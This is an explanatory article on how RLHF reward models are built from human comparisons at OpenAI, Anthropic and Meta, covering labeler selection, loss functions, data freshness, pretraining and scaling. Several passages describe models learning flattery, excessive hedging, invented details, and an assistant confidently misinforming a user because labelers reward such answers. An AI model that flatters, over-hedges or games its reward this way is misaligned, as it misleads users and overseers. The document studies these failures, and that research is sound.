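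| Instructions | Likely ranking, best first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training data | Careful or blunt, then refusal | Helpfulness comes first |
| OpenAI, final evaluations | Careful, refusal, blunt | In medicine, extra helpfulness can't make up for a false or risky answer |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | Careful first; the rest depends on whether the worker notices the error | Sensitive questions call for humility and expert advice |
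| Meta, helpfulness | Careful or blunt, then refusal | The user asked for information |
| Meta, safety | Careful, refusal, blunt | The best response explains the risks and then informs |

The careful answer does well under every set of instructions. But labelers can only choose among the answers the models write, and if those are the blunt answer and the refusal, the choice depends on the instructions. OpenAI's training labelers would tend to favor the blunt answer, which its evaluators would then mark down. Meta's labelers could make opposite choices for the two qualities.

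### Choosing labelers and measuring agreement

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It selected them with a four-part screening:

- **Flagging:** Candidates marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the results with their own.
- **Ranking:** Candidates ranked several answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
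- **Writing:** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that required some nuance, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7.
- **Coverage:** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to put together a team with broad knowledge.

The researchers looked for labelers who agreed with them about 75% of the time on flagging and ranking and who earned a writing grade of 6, though they made the final choice by judgment. They were therefore partly selecting people who already shared their preferences.

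Anthropic had another reason to choose its regular workers by their writing rather than by agreement. When Bai and colleagues tried having workers review one another's choices, those who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the answers were harder to tell apart. Dismissing workers with low scores would have removed some of the people Anthropic most wanted to keep.

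OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group from the same two companies, which hadn't gone through the screening or produced any training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues didn't explain the difference. Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the unscreened labelers were better. Meta's annotators agreed more often when one answer was clearly better than the other.

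At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's results, but OpenAI's figures measure how often labelers agreed with each other, not with researchers. A closer comparison is the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, which was an easier task. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, presumably because it had averaged out some individual workers' mistakes.

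Labelers can agree and still be wrong, as they were when they rewarded copied summaries. The same agreement rate can also come from very different patterns of opinion. Two labelers would agree about 73% of the time if every comparison had a favorite that 84% of people chose, or if everyone made the same choice in 45% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest. The training data can't show which pattern is closer to the truth, because OpenAI saved money by having most comparisons judged by only one labeler each. When opinion is evenly split, the reward model's loss is lowest if it gives both answers the same score, even if each half of the labelers has a firm preference.

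### Whose preferences the reward model learned

A reward model trained on these choices represents what a small group of paid labelers preferred under particular instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had merely learned the habits of individual labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the choices made by the held-out labelers, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the training groups. The drop of about three points suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. But the labelers all came from the same two companies and worked for the same researchers, so the result provides little evidence about the preferences of other people.

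The labelers' backgrounds depended on how each company hired. Of the 19 OpenAI labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Anthropic used American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and others from Upwork. In its survey, 68% of the 28 regular workers and 82% of the 115 others described themselves as white.

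Ouyang and colleagues raised four caveats about whose preferences they had trained the model to follow. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they often disagreed. The researchers had shaped the labelers' choices by writing the instructions and settling difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers had determined which requests the model learned from, and a customer may want something that is bad for its own users, such as a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible. Finally, OpenAI's customers did not represent everyone who used language models or was affected by them.

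"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" set out only to show that the method could align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application. The paper did not claim that this was the right group, and it said that no single system could match everyone's preferences or make trade-offs everyone would endorse. It suggested that developers might train models that could adapt to different groups, and that some labelers' views should perhaps count for more when a text mainly affects a minority they belong to. This is a reasonable defense of an experiment, but it is less convincing for a product, and OpenAI's customers were already using InstructGPT.

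### How rewarding humility may have led to hedging

The researchers' own influence may explain one of InstructGPT's faults, excessive hedging. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict the result accurately. It then listed factors such as the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

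Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. A labeler who doesn't know the right answer may well follow this instruction by choosing the response that sounds less certain. After enough such choices, the reward model scores hedging higher even when the answer is obvious, and the policy learns to hedge everywhere. They proposed the same remedy as for false premises, and again did not test it. They also didn't compare labels collected with and without the instruction, and the pumpkin example was also hand-picked.

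Anthropic also asked for humility, but its model seems to have hedged less than InstructGPT in one case where the two can be compared. Bai and colleagues gave their model some of OpenAI's example prompts, including a request for a simple explanation of the "anxiety lump" people feel in their chest. InstructGPT's answer began with "a variety of factors" and discussed several of them. Anthropic's model attributed the feeling to stress hormones in its first sentence. A single example can't show why the models differed, but Anthropic had also told its workers that an assistant could fail by being indirect and that humility did not excuse irrelevant chatter.

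## What labelers compared, and which models wrote the answers

A reward model also depends on which models wrote the answers that labelers compared and on how labelers recorded their choices. OpenAI's labelers ranked up to nine answers at a time, mostly from models trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Labelers at Anthropic and Meta compared two answers at a time, and both companies kept replacing the models that wrote the answers with better ones.

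### Ranking four to nine answers

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers to each prompt and asked for a ranking, so a labeler had to read and interpret the customer's prompt only once to judge several answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

The researchers tried the simplest way to use the rankings, which was to split them into pairs, shuffle the pairs from all prompts together and train on each pair as if it were a separate comparison. The reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. It matched the training comparisons too closely and predicted new ones less well.

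In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled pairs can adjust the network on the same answer eight times. This repetition was part of the problem. OpenAI's reward models tended to overfit when trained on the data more than once, and a single pass through the shuffled pairs had much the same effect.

The pairs also contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Four answers form six pairs, and six independent choices could turn out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are possible rankings. With nine answers, the 36 choices could turn out in about 69 billion ways, of which only 362,880 are possible rankings.

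The researchers cured the overfitting by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The network scores each of the K answers once, and the loss for that prompt is the ordinary pairwise loss averaged over all its pairs:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler ranked higher, y_l is the one ranked lower, and the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. Suppose a labeler ranks four answers and the reward model scores them 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst. Of the six pairs, three have a score gap of 1, two a gap of 2 and one a gap of 3. The loss is therefore (3 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.13 + 0.05)/6, or about 0.21.

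Each answer now contributes to one adjustment of the network instead of K − 1. The formula divides by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four, despite having six times as many pairs. This also saves computation, because nine answers need only nine passes through the network, while processing each pair separately would need at least 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model became much better at predicting comparisons it had not trained on.

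The formula still treats every pair in a ranking alike. A labeler may be certain which of nine answers is best and almost indifferent between the fifth and sixth, but in both cases the loss uses only which answer the labeler ranked higher.

### A choice at every turn

Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two answers at every turn of a conversation and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so workers could not declare a tie. Bai and colleagues discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

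Since the conversation continued from the chosen answer, each comparison affected the ones that followed. Bai and colleagues noted that helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while conversations in which workers picked the more harmful answer got worse. The helpfulness data therefore probably contains relatively few examples of an assistant recovering from a bad answer, except where both answers were bad. The reward model was somewhat more accurate on the first turn and about equally accurate on all later ones, so longer conversations did not make its task much harder.

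Lambert raises another difficulty with this format, crediting a question from John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers. People who write the prompt may prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model trained on their choices would then reward flattery. Having someone else choose would help, but it is hardly practical in a live conversation because the writer would have to wait for each choice before sending the next message.

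### How much better the chosen answer was

Meta's annotators also chose between two answers, and then marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure). Touvron and colleagues used these ratings in training. The ordinary loss takes no account of how much better people think an answer is, so Meta added that information by subtracting a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores:

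loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference between the two answers. If the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Without a margin, the loss would be 0.69 if both answers had the same score. To bring the loss back down to 0.31 with the margin, training has to widen the gap to 2 points.

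The researchers trained the helpfulness reward model with a set of small margins and with a set of larger ones, and compared both versions with a model trained without margins. They measured how often each model scored the annotator's choice higher on comparisons held out from training.

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
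|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The improvement is small, at most 1.6 points on the clearest comparisons and half a point overall. The large margin did slightly better than the small one where answers clearly differed and slightly worse on near-ties. Touvron and colleagues thought the clear cases mattered most for improving Llama 2-Chat.

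Margins had a larger effect on the scores, pushing them towards two extremes, and the large margin did so more strongly. The researchers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards, and suggested more work on calibration. With a margin, score gaps also no longer translate directly into probabilities, so a gap of 2 doesn't mean that people are expected to pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

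When annotators saw a negligible difference or were unsure, the reward model predicted their choice only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to discard weak preferences. Meta kept these pairs and gave them a margin of zero. They may still be useful, because near-random choices pull the two answers' scores together, and answers that people can hardly tell apart should have similar scores.

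### How many comparisons the companies collected

Touvron and colleagues listed the size of Meta's dataset alongside the sizes of several public datasets, including one from Anthropic and OpenAI's summaries.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 88 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 46 |
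| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 234 |

Meta had more than eight times as many comparisons as Anthropic. Its conversations and answers were also longer, so by a rough calculation from the average lengths, its dataset contained about 30 times as much text. (The count for OpenAI's summaries is well above the 64,832 comparisons in the final dataset that Stiennon and colleagues described, presumably because the public release included more than that dataset.)

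The InstructGPT comparisons are missing from the list, but there must have been between about 200,000 and 1.2 million, since the reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts with 6 to 36 pairs each. Even 1.2 million comparisons would represent fewer independent judgments than Meta's total, because so many of the pairs follow from others in the same ranking.

Meta collected its data in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The last three batches supplied 45% of the total. The company was adding annotators, and its existing ones were getting faster. It also asked for longer conversations, so the average example (the earlier turns plus one answer) grew from about 550 tokens to about 1,000.

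Annotators started with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones meant to teach the model new skills. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with each batch when collection ended at a million comparisons, and Touvron and colleagues took this as a sign that more comparisons would have improved it further.

### Why comparisons go stale

During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers become less and less like the ones that labelers compared. Suppose people ask for packing lists for a winter hike, and half of the early answers leave out warm clothes. Labelers prefer the lists that include them, so the reward model learns to score warm clothes highly, and soon the policy includes them every time. The answers then differ in other ways, such as whether the hiker could carry everything on the list. Few of the old comparisons show which lists are better in this respect, and the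 reward model may still give higher scores to lists with more warm clothes than the hiker needs.

More comparisons of the old answers would not necessarily fix the problem, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed with a short argument. Write L₁(θ) for the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the supervised model, and Lᵢ(θ) for its average loss on pairs from the policy after some training. With unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's answers, training finds the parameters θ° that make L₁ as small as possible. But to score the current policy's answers, developers need the parameters θ* that make Lᵢ as small as possible. By definition,

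Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

and in general the two sides are equal only before the policy has changed. Training on more of the old pairs brings the reward model closer to θ°, which is the wrong target.

The argument assumes that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. If one did, it would be the best setting for both kinds of answers, and enough old comparisons could in principle reveal it. The assumption is almost certainly true of any real reward model. But the inequality doesn't give the size of the difference, so only experiments can show how quickly comparisons become outdated.

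InstructGPT was exposed to this problem because most of the answers its labelers compared came from supervised models, and only some came from PPO policies. The KL penalty partly protected against it.

### Anthropic's three rounds of data

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began with a 52-billion-parameter language model that behaved as if each conversation followed examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Workers compared its answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. In the second round, the researchers used this reward model to pick the answers for workers to compare by rejection sampling, usually from 16 candidates. Policies trained with reinforcement learning wrote the answers in the last round, called "online", and the researchers replaced these policies about once a week for roughly five weeks.

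| Round | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The researchers wanted the online round because they had found their reward models less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a shortage of high-scoring answers in the training data. A policy trained to get high scores produces such answers. In each round, they added the new comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and used those reward models to train new policies. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, they also deployed several versions of the policy at once, from different stages of training, for workers to talk to.

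The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on all three rounds, measured on held-out comparisons from each. Bai and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy on later rounds to better answers rather than worse data. The later answers were better, at least by the reward model's own scores, and two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. A model that picks the better of two good answers 67% of the time can be more useful for improving a strong policy than one that can detect only obvious failures. Some of the decline may also come from the smaller number of online comparisons in the training data.

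Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with online data to the earlier ones. But the new policies drew on about 20% more comparisons, and the researchers had also improved the training settings and let the reward model process longer conversations. To control for these differences, they trained one reward model on about 44,000 base helpfulness comparisons and another on a mixture of about the same size, with about 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from each of the three rounds. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings, and workers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixture's reward model.

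This is good evidence that a mixture containing later comparisons is more useful than the same number of early ones, though it doesn't prove that the better answers were the reason. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their workers had changed during the project and had probably improved, so the later choices may have been more careful. The two policies also trained on different prompts, because each run combined prompts from its own set of comparisons with some written by a model. Since the mixture included both later rounds, the experiment can't show how much reinforcement learning added beyond the simpler step of rejection sampling.

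### Meta's weekly batches

Meta planned from the start to collect comparisons repeatedly for Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model changes, so they gathered new comparisons with the latest versions before each round of tuning. They took the two answers in a comparison from different variants of the model and varied how much randomness each used when choosing words, which made annotators less likely to see two nearly identical answers.

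The company trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers. After that, it also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model.

Meta's researchers found that a model could lose abilities when they replaced all the old training material with new material. They had trained RLHF-V3 only on answers sampled from RLHF-V2, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds they added the best answers from all previous versions and reported that this fixed the problem, though they gave no figures. These answers were used to train the policy, not the reward model, but Meta also kept its old reward-model comparisons as it collected new ones.

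As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators found it harder to choose between answers. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs they rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. The largest margins in the loss therefore applied to a shrinking share of the new data. Anthropic's falling accuracy probably reflects the same difficulty. Once a policy is good, each new comparison costs at least as much to collect as before and is less likely to show a clear difference.

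Meta's results are weaker evidence for fresh comparisons than Anthropic's controlled experiment, because Meta's data also grew in volume, length and difficulty as its models improved. Meta also kept public comparisons, which contained almost no answers from its own models, and saw no apparent harm. Its experience therefore supports adding fresh comparisons but gives no reason to discard the others.

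### Whether the answers have to be fresh

Researchers call comparisons "on-policy" when the answers come from the model they are training. Work on preferences uses the term fairly loosely, and Lambert applies it to answers from the same family of models. He describes collecting such data as a commercial routine in which a vendor might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and he puts the cost of a smaller contract at about $500,000. But he writes that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented", and he infers it partly from reports on early versions of Claude and on Llama 2, which describe several rounds of training.

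More direct tests have appeared since then. For one experiment in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), researchers trained reward models on pairs of answers from different sources, then used each reward model to train the same kind of policy, a model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replaced the labelers and also judged the results. The final policy had a win rate of 26.8% when the compared answers came from its own starting model, and 22.4% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model. Its score on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, was 0.304 in the first case and 0.280 in the second. The stronger model's answers led to worse results, presumably because the reward model learned to distinguish between kinds of answers that the policy didn't write.

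Using both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. *Chasing the Tail* suggests that the reward model learned superficial features from the stronger model's answers, and that these features made GPT-4.1 more likely to prefer an answer without making it more accurate. A human judge might have chosen differently, and the experiment covers only one combination of models.

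*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar result for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own answers and, separately, on pairs from a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on its own answers improved the model in 10 of 14 settings. Training on the smaller model's answers never improved it by more than 1.7 points, and often left it about the same or slightly worse. The smaller model's answers may also have been worse, but *CroCo* attributes the difference to their source. Because no reward model was involved, this is only indirect evidence about how reward models become outdated.

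Even if the answers have to be fresh, developers may be able to get more out of old human choices. Ackermann and colleagues proposed giving each old comparison a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write its two answers:

w = [πᵢ(chosen) / π₁(chosen)] × [πᵢ(rejected) / π₁(rejected)]

Here π₁ is the probability of an answer under the supervised model, and πᵢ is its probability under the current policy. If the policy has become three times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. If it has become a tenth as likely to write each answer, the weight is 0.01, so the comparison hardly counts. People's preferences don't appear in the formula because the method assumes that their choice between two given answers doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

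In theory the reward model would need retraining after every policy update, but that would take far too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues retrained it only at intervals. Their method outperformed standard PPO on Reddit summaries and on a set of chatbot instructions, without any new labels. But it can't add information that the old comparisons lack. If the policy now writes answers that the supervised model almost never wrote, a few old pairs get enormous weights and the reward model depends on those few comparisons. The researchers' bound on the reward model's error also grows with the largest weight.

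*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another way to update a reward model during training. Researchers trained a reward model on older comparisons, then repeatedly adapted it to the current policy's answers. The policy learned faster and did better on separate test prompts than it did with a fixed reward model.

Developers who collect new comparisons also have to decide what to do with the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of collection, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. They tried training each new reward model on only the latest comparisons, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Using everything worked far better than the alternatives. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since by the last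 round the combined set was four times as large as the newest batch.

Wolf and colleagues also found that starting each policy from the supervised model was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. These policies had only 410 million parameters, and the simulated labeler applied one fixed standard, so human comparisons of a large chat model's answers might stop helping after fewer or more rounds.

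## Model size, pretraining and transfer across tasks

New human comparisons are expensive, and a general assistant needs them for many kinds of request, so developers looked for ways to train reward models with fewer of them. A reward model that starts as a copy of a larger language model already contains more information about subjects such as medicine, poetry and French, so it may need fewer examples to learn which answers people prefer. Developers can also train it first on existing human judgments, such as votes on internet forums. Both methods depend on transfer, meaning that what a model learns from one kind of text helps it judge another.

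### Where comparisons beat imitation

Without a reward model, developers can still crudely compare two answers by using a language model trained to imitate good ones and choosing the answer to which it assigns the higher average probability per token. Askell and colleagues tested how much a reward model improves on this method. They trained some models to imitate the better answer in each pair and others to score it above the worse one, then measured how often each kind picked the better answer in new pairs.

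The reward models did much better than the other method on tasks where answers range from poor to excellent, such as choosing the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of an event or the more pleasant of two situations. This advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about equally well on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as judging whether an action is morally acceptable.

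Askell and colleagues found this fairly intuitive. When examples vary in quality, imitation learning must either use only the best ones, which are few, or copy mediocre ones too. A reward model can learn something even from a choice between two mediocre summaries.

Their largest right-or-wrong test used about 500,000 Python functions. Models generated eight versions of each, and automatic tests marked each version correct or incorrect. The researchers then had the imitation model and the reward model each rank 100 new versions of a function, and checked whether the top-ranked version worked. Imitation did about as well as the reward model, but the models had already been trained on a great deal of Python, which made imitation unusually strong. Other researchers, training on only a few thousand math problems, had found that a trained judge gained more from extra data than imitation did. The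 two kinds of task also overlap, since code either passes or fails its tests but can also be elegant or clumsy.

For a general assistant the result was encouraging, because most of what OpenAI's customers asked for has no single right answer.

### Pretraining on votes and reverted edits

Askell and colleagues then added a training stage, called preference model pretraining, between learning to predict internet text and learning from paid labelers' comparisons. It used three public sources in which people had, in effect, already compared two texts.

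| Source | The two texts | Which one counted as better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Two answers to one question | The one with the higher score, based on upvotes and on whether the asker accepted it | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | Two comment threads that differ only in the last comment | The one whose last comment had more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | A section before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism | The restored version | 1.4 million |

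A Stack Exchange answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Two answers could form a pair if their scores differed. Answers with 12 and 15 upvotes both scored 4, so they could form a pair only if the asker had accepted one of them. On Reddit, the researchers used only forums they considered good, such as those for science questions, personal finance and relationship advice. They left out a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, because it overlapped with one of their tests of moral judgment.

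The researchers did not train on these pairs directly. They turned each pair, in which text A was better than text B, into two new ones:

GOOD: A > BAD: A

BAD: B > GOOD: B

Each new pair contains the same text twice with different labels, and the model learns to score the correctly labeled version higher. It learns that A is good and B is bad without having to score A itself above B.

During this stage, the researchers also trained the model to imitate the better text in each pair, adding the two losses together. Both losses were necessary. Imitation alone made almost no difference. Training on the pairs alone helped when few human comparisons followed, but with more of them the model did worse than one without this pretraining. Askell and colleagues suspected that the model trained only on pairs had learned trivial features, such as length, and that adding imitation forced it to learn more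 about the language.

Finally, they fine-tuned the model on a small set of comparisons for each target task. The tasks covered summaries, continuations of events and five sets of ethical questions. With 500 comparisons, pretraining on all three sources clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, large models still benefited, though less. Pretraining therefore partly made up for a lack of labeled comparisons. It helped even when the sources had little in common with the target task, such as when a model pretrained on Stack Exchange answers was fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts.

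Anthropic used the same pretraining for the reward models behind its helpful and harmless assistant. It then trained them on about 140,000 or more human comparisons, so they probably gained less from pretraining than the models in these small tests.

### Why "good" and "bad" transferred better than a ranking

Pretraining on the GOOD and BAD labels worked better than pretraining on the original ranked pairs, even though reward models had their biggest advantage on ranked tasks. Average accuracy was about 5 points higher when pretraining was followed by training on 500 human comparisons, and about 2 points higher with 5,000.

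Pretraining on labels of good and bad transferred better to other tasks than pretraining on ranked pairs. This surprised some of the researchers, who later suggested that a model trained on ranked pairs learns a detailed order that may be wrong for another task. Programmers on Stack Exchange might vote for a terse answer of four lines of code, while someone chatting with an assistant wants the code explained. The model would then have to unlearn part of its old order before it could learn the new one. With labels of good and bad, it would learn similar features without such a rigid order.

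To test this, the researchers put 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order and trained reward models to learn it from pairs of symbols. Some models first trained on a scrambled version of the order, with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Another first learned only whether each symbol belonged in the top or bottom half. The more scrambled the first order was, the more pairs a model needed to learn the real one, and beyond a certain point it did worse than a model without pretraining. Learning only the halves first helped about as much as training on a moderately scrambled order.

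So the cruder labels are a safer choice. They help less than a ranking close to the one labelers will use, but more than a very different one. The experiment supports the explanation, although it can't show how much Stack Exchange's ranking differs from chat assistant users' preferences.

Askell and colleagues also tried a variant that needs only one human text per pair, replacing the worse Reddit comment with one written by a language model. This transferred much better to continuing events and somewhat better to summaries, possibly because both tasks contain text written by models. Results on ethical questions were mixed.

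### How much accuracy size bought

Bai and colleagues trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, and also with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They wanted to know whether to spend money on larger models or on more data, and fitted a formula to the results on helpfulness:

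accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If log means the natural logarithm, the formula gives the following accuracies.

| Parameters | 10,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons | 80,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 62.6% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| 810 million | 65.5% | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| 52 billion | 68.4% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

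Doubling the number of comparisons adds about one point of accuracy, and doubling the number of parameters adds about half a point. Developers would need a model more than four times as large to get the same gain as doubling the comparisons. According to the formula, an 810-million-parameter model with 80,000 comparisons is about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter model with 10,000.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because people often disagree and no model can predict all of their choices. It also didn't hold when Bai and colleagues trained the same models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, where performance changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They wondered whether this happened because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. Larger reward models also lost less accuracy when the researchers changed the mix of helpful and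 harmless data, a benefit the formula doesn't capture.

OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable. That also made it a worse starting point for PPO's value function, which estimates how much reward the policy will earn and which OpenAI initialized as a copy of the reward model. With a reward model that large, PPO training of the largest policy would have required running four networks of 175 billion parameters each: the policy, the supervised model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that smaller reward models trained stably at many settings and led to equally strong policies.

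Meta's researchers found that larger reward models did better than smaller ones trained on a similar amount of data. They expected any gain in accuracy to carry over directly to Llama 2-Chat, other things being equal. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that such gains don't always carry over.

### Why Meta started from its chat models

A reward model's starting point also affects what it can evaluate. Meta built its reward model from checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its chat models, so that it would have the same knowledge as the chat model. Meta's researchers worried that a reward model without that knowledge might favor hallucinations, or invented facts.

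Suppose a user asks who designed the library in a small town. The policy has learned the architect's name from its training text, but a smaller reward model hasn't. The reward model then can't distinguish the right name from an invented one, so it can only score answers on qualities such as fluency and detail. An invented answer that adds a date and an anecdote may well score higher. Reinforcement learning would then train the policy to make up details, even though it could have given the correct name.

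Meta gave this as a reason for its design, not as an experimental result. A shared starting point also can't guarantee that the reward model's scores will reflect the information it contains. The model is trained on annotators' choices, and annotators who don't know the architect either may prefer the anecdote.

OpenAI's results don't settle how much a reward model's factual knowledge matters. Its 6-billion-parameter reward model contained less knowledge than its largest policy, yet InstructGPT's outputs included made-up facts less often than GPT-3's on tasks such as summarization. But in those tasks the prompt contains the facts, so the reward model only has to compare the answer with the prompt. OpenAI also got similar results whether it started the reward model from plain GPT-3, from its supervised model or from a version fine-tuned on nine public datasets. All three were versions of GPT-3,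 so they probably differed little in factual knowledge.

### Summaries and conversations in one model

One worry about general-purpose reward models was that learning to judge a new task might make them worse at old ones. Bai and colleagues tested this with the summary comparisons that OpenAI had collected in 2020. They rewrote each one as a conversation in which a person asks for a summary of an article and the assistant provides it. They trained reward models on the helpful and harmless conversations alone, on the summaries alone, and on both together. Large models trained on both were as accurate on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

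This experiment is good evidence that a large reward model can apply two standards at once. However, the two tasks were easy to tell apart, since every summary followed the same request, and the tasks seldom called for opposite judgments. The experiment shows that the tasks didn't interfere with each other, but not that learning to judge summaries made the model better at judging conversations.

Meta's experience with public comparisons, which did not appear to harm its reward models, supports the same conclusion. Its final helpfulness model agreed with people on 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 75.5% of OpenAI's summary comparisons and 80.0% of a Stanford collection of forum comparisons. Meta had included public datasets like these in training, so the figures are weak evidence of how the model would judge a task it had never seen.

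### Requests that labelers couldn't judge

All of these accuracies measure agreement with whoever made the comparisons. When labelers can't tell which answer is right, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still score the wrong answer higher. More parameters or more comparisons from the same people would only make the model better at predicting their mistakes.

Anthropic's researchers published a conversation that shows how much a labeler might need to know. One of them asked the assistant why a program running under Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many machines, never responded to the shutdown signal. The assistant suggested that Kubernetes wasn't passing on the signal. When the researcher objected that Kubernetes is explicitly documented to send it, the assistant insisted that it doesn't by default. To someone who has never used Kubernetes, the reply looks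 patient and well informed.

In a second example, which a quick search could check, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In the first, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the second, it confidently explains the process but gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win out of 538. The reward models scored the second answer much higher. The researchers pointed out that the reward models had trained only on answers written by models, not by people, which may partly explain the mistake.

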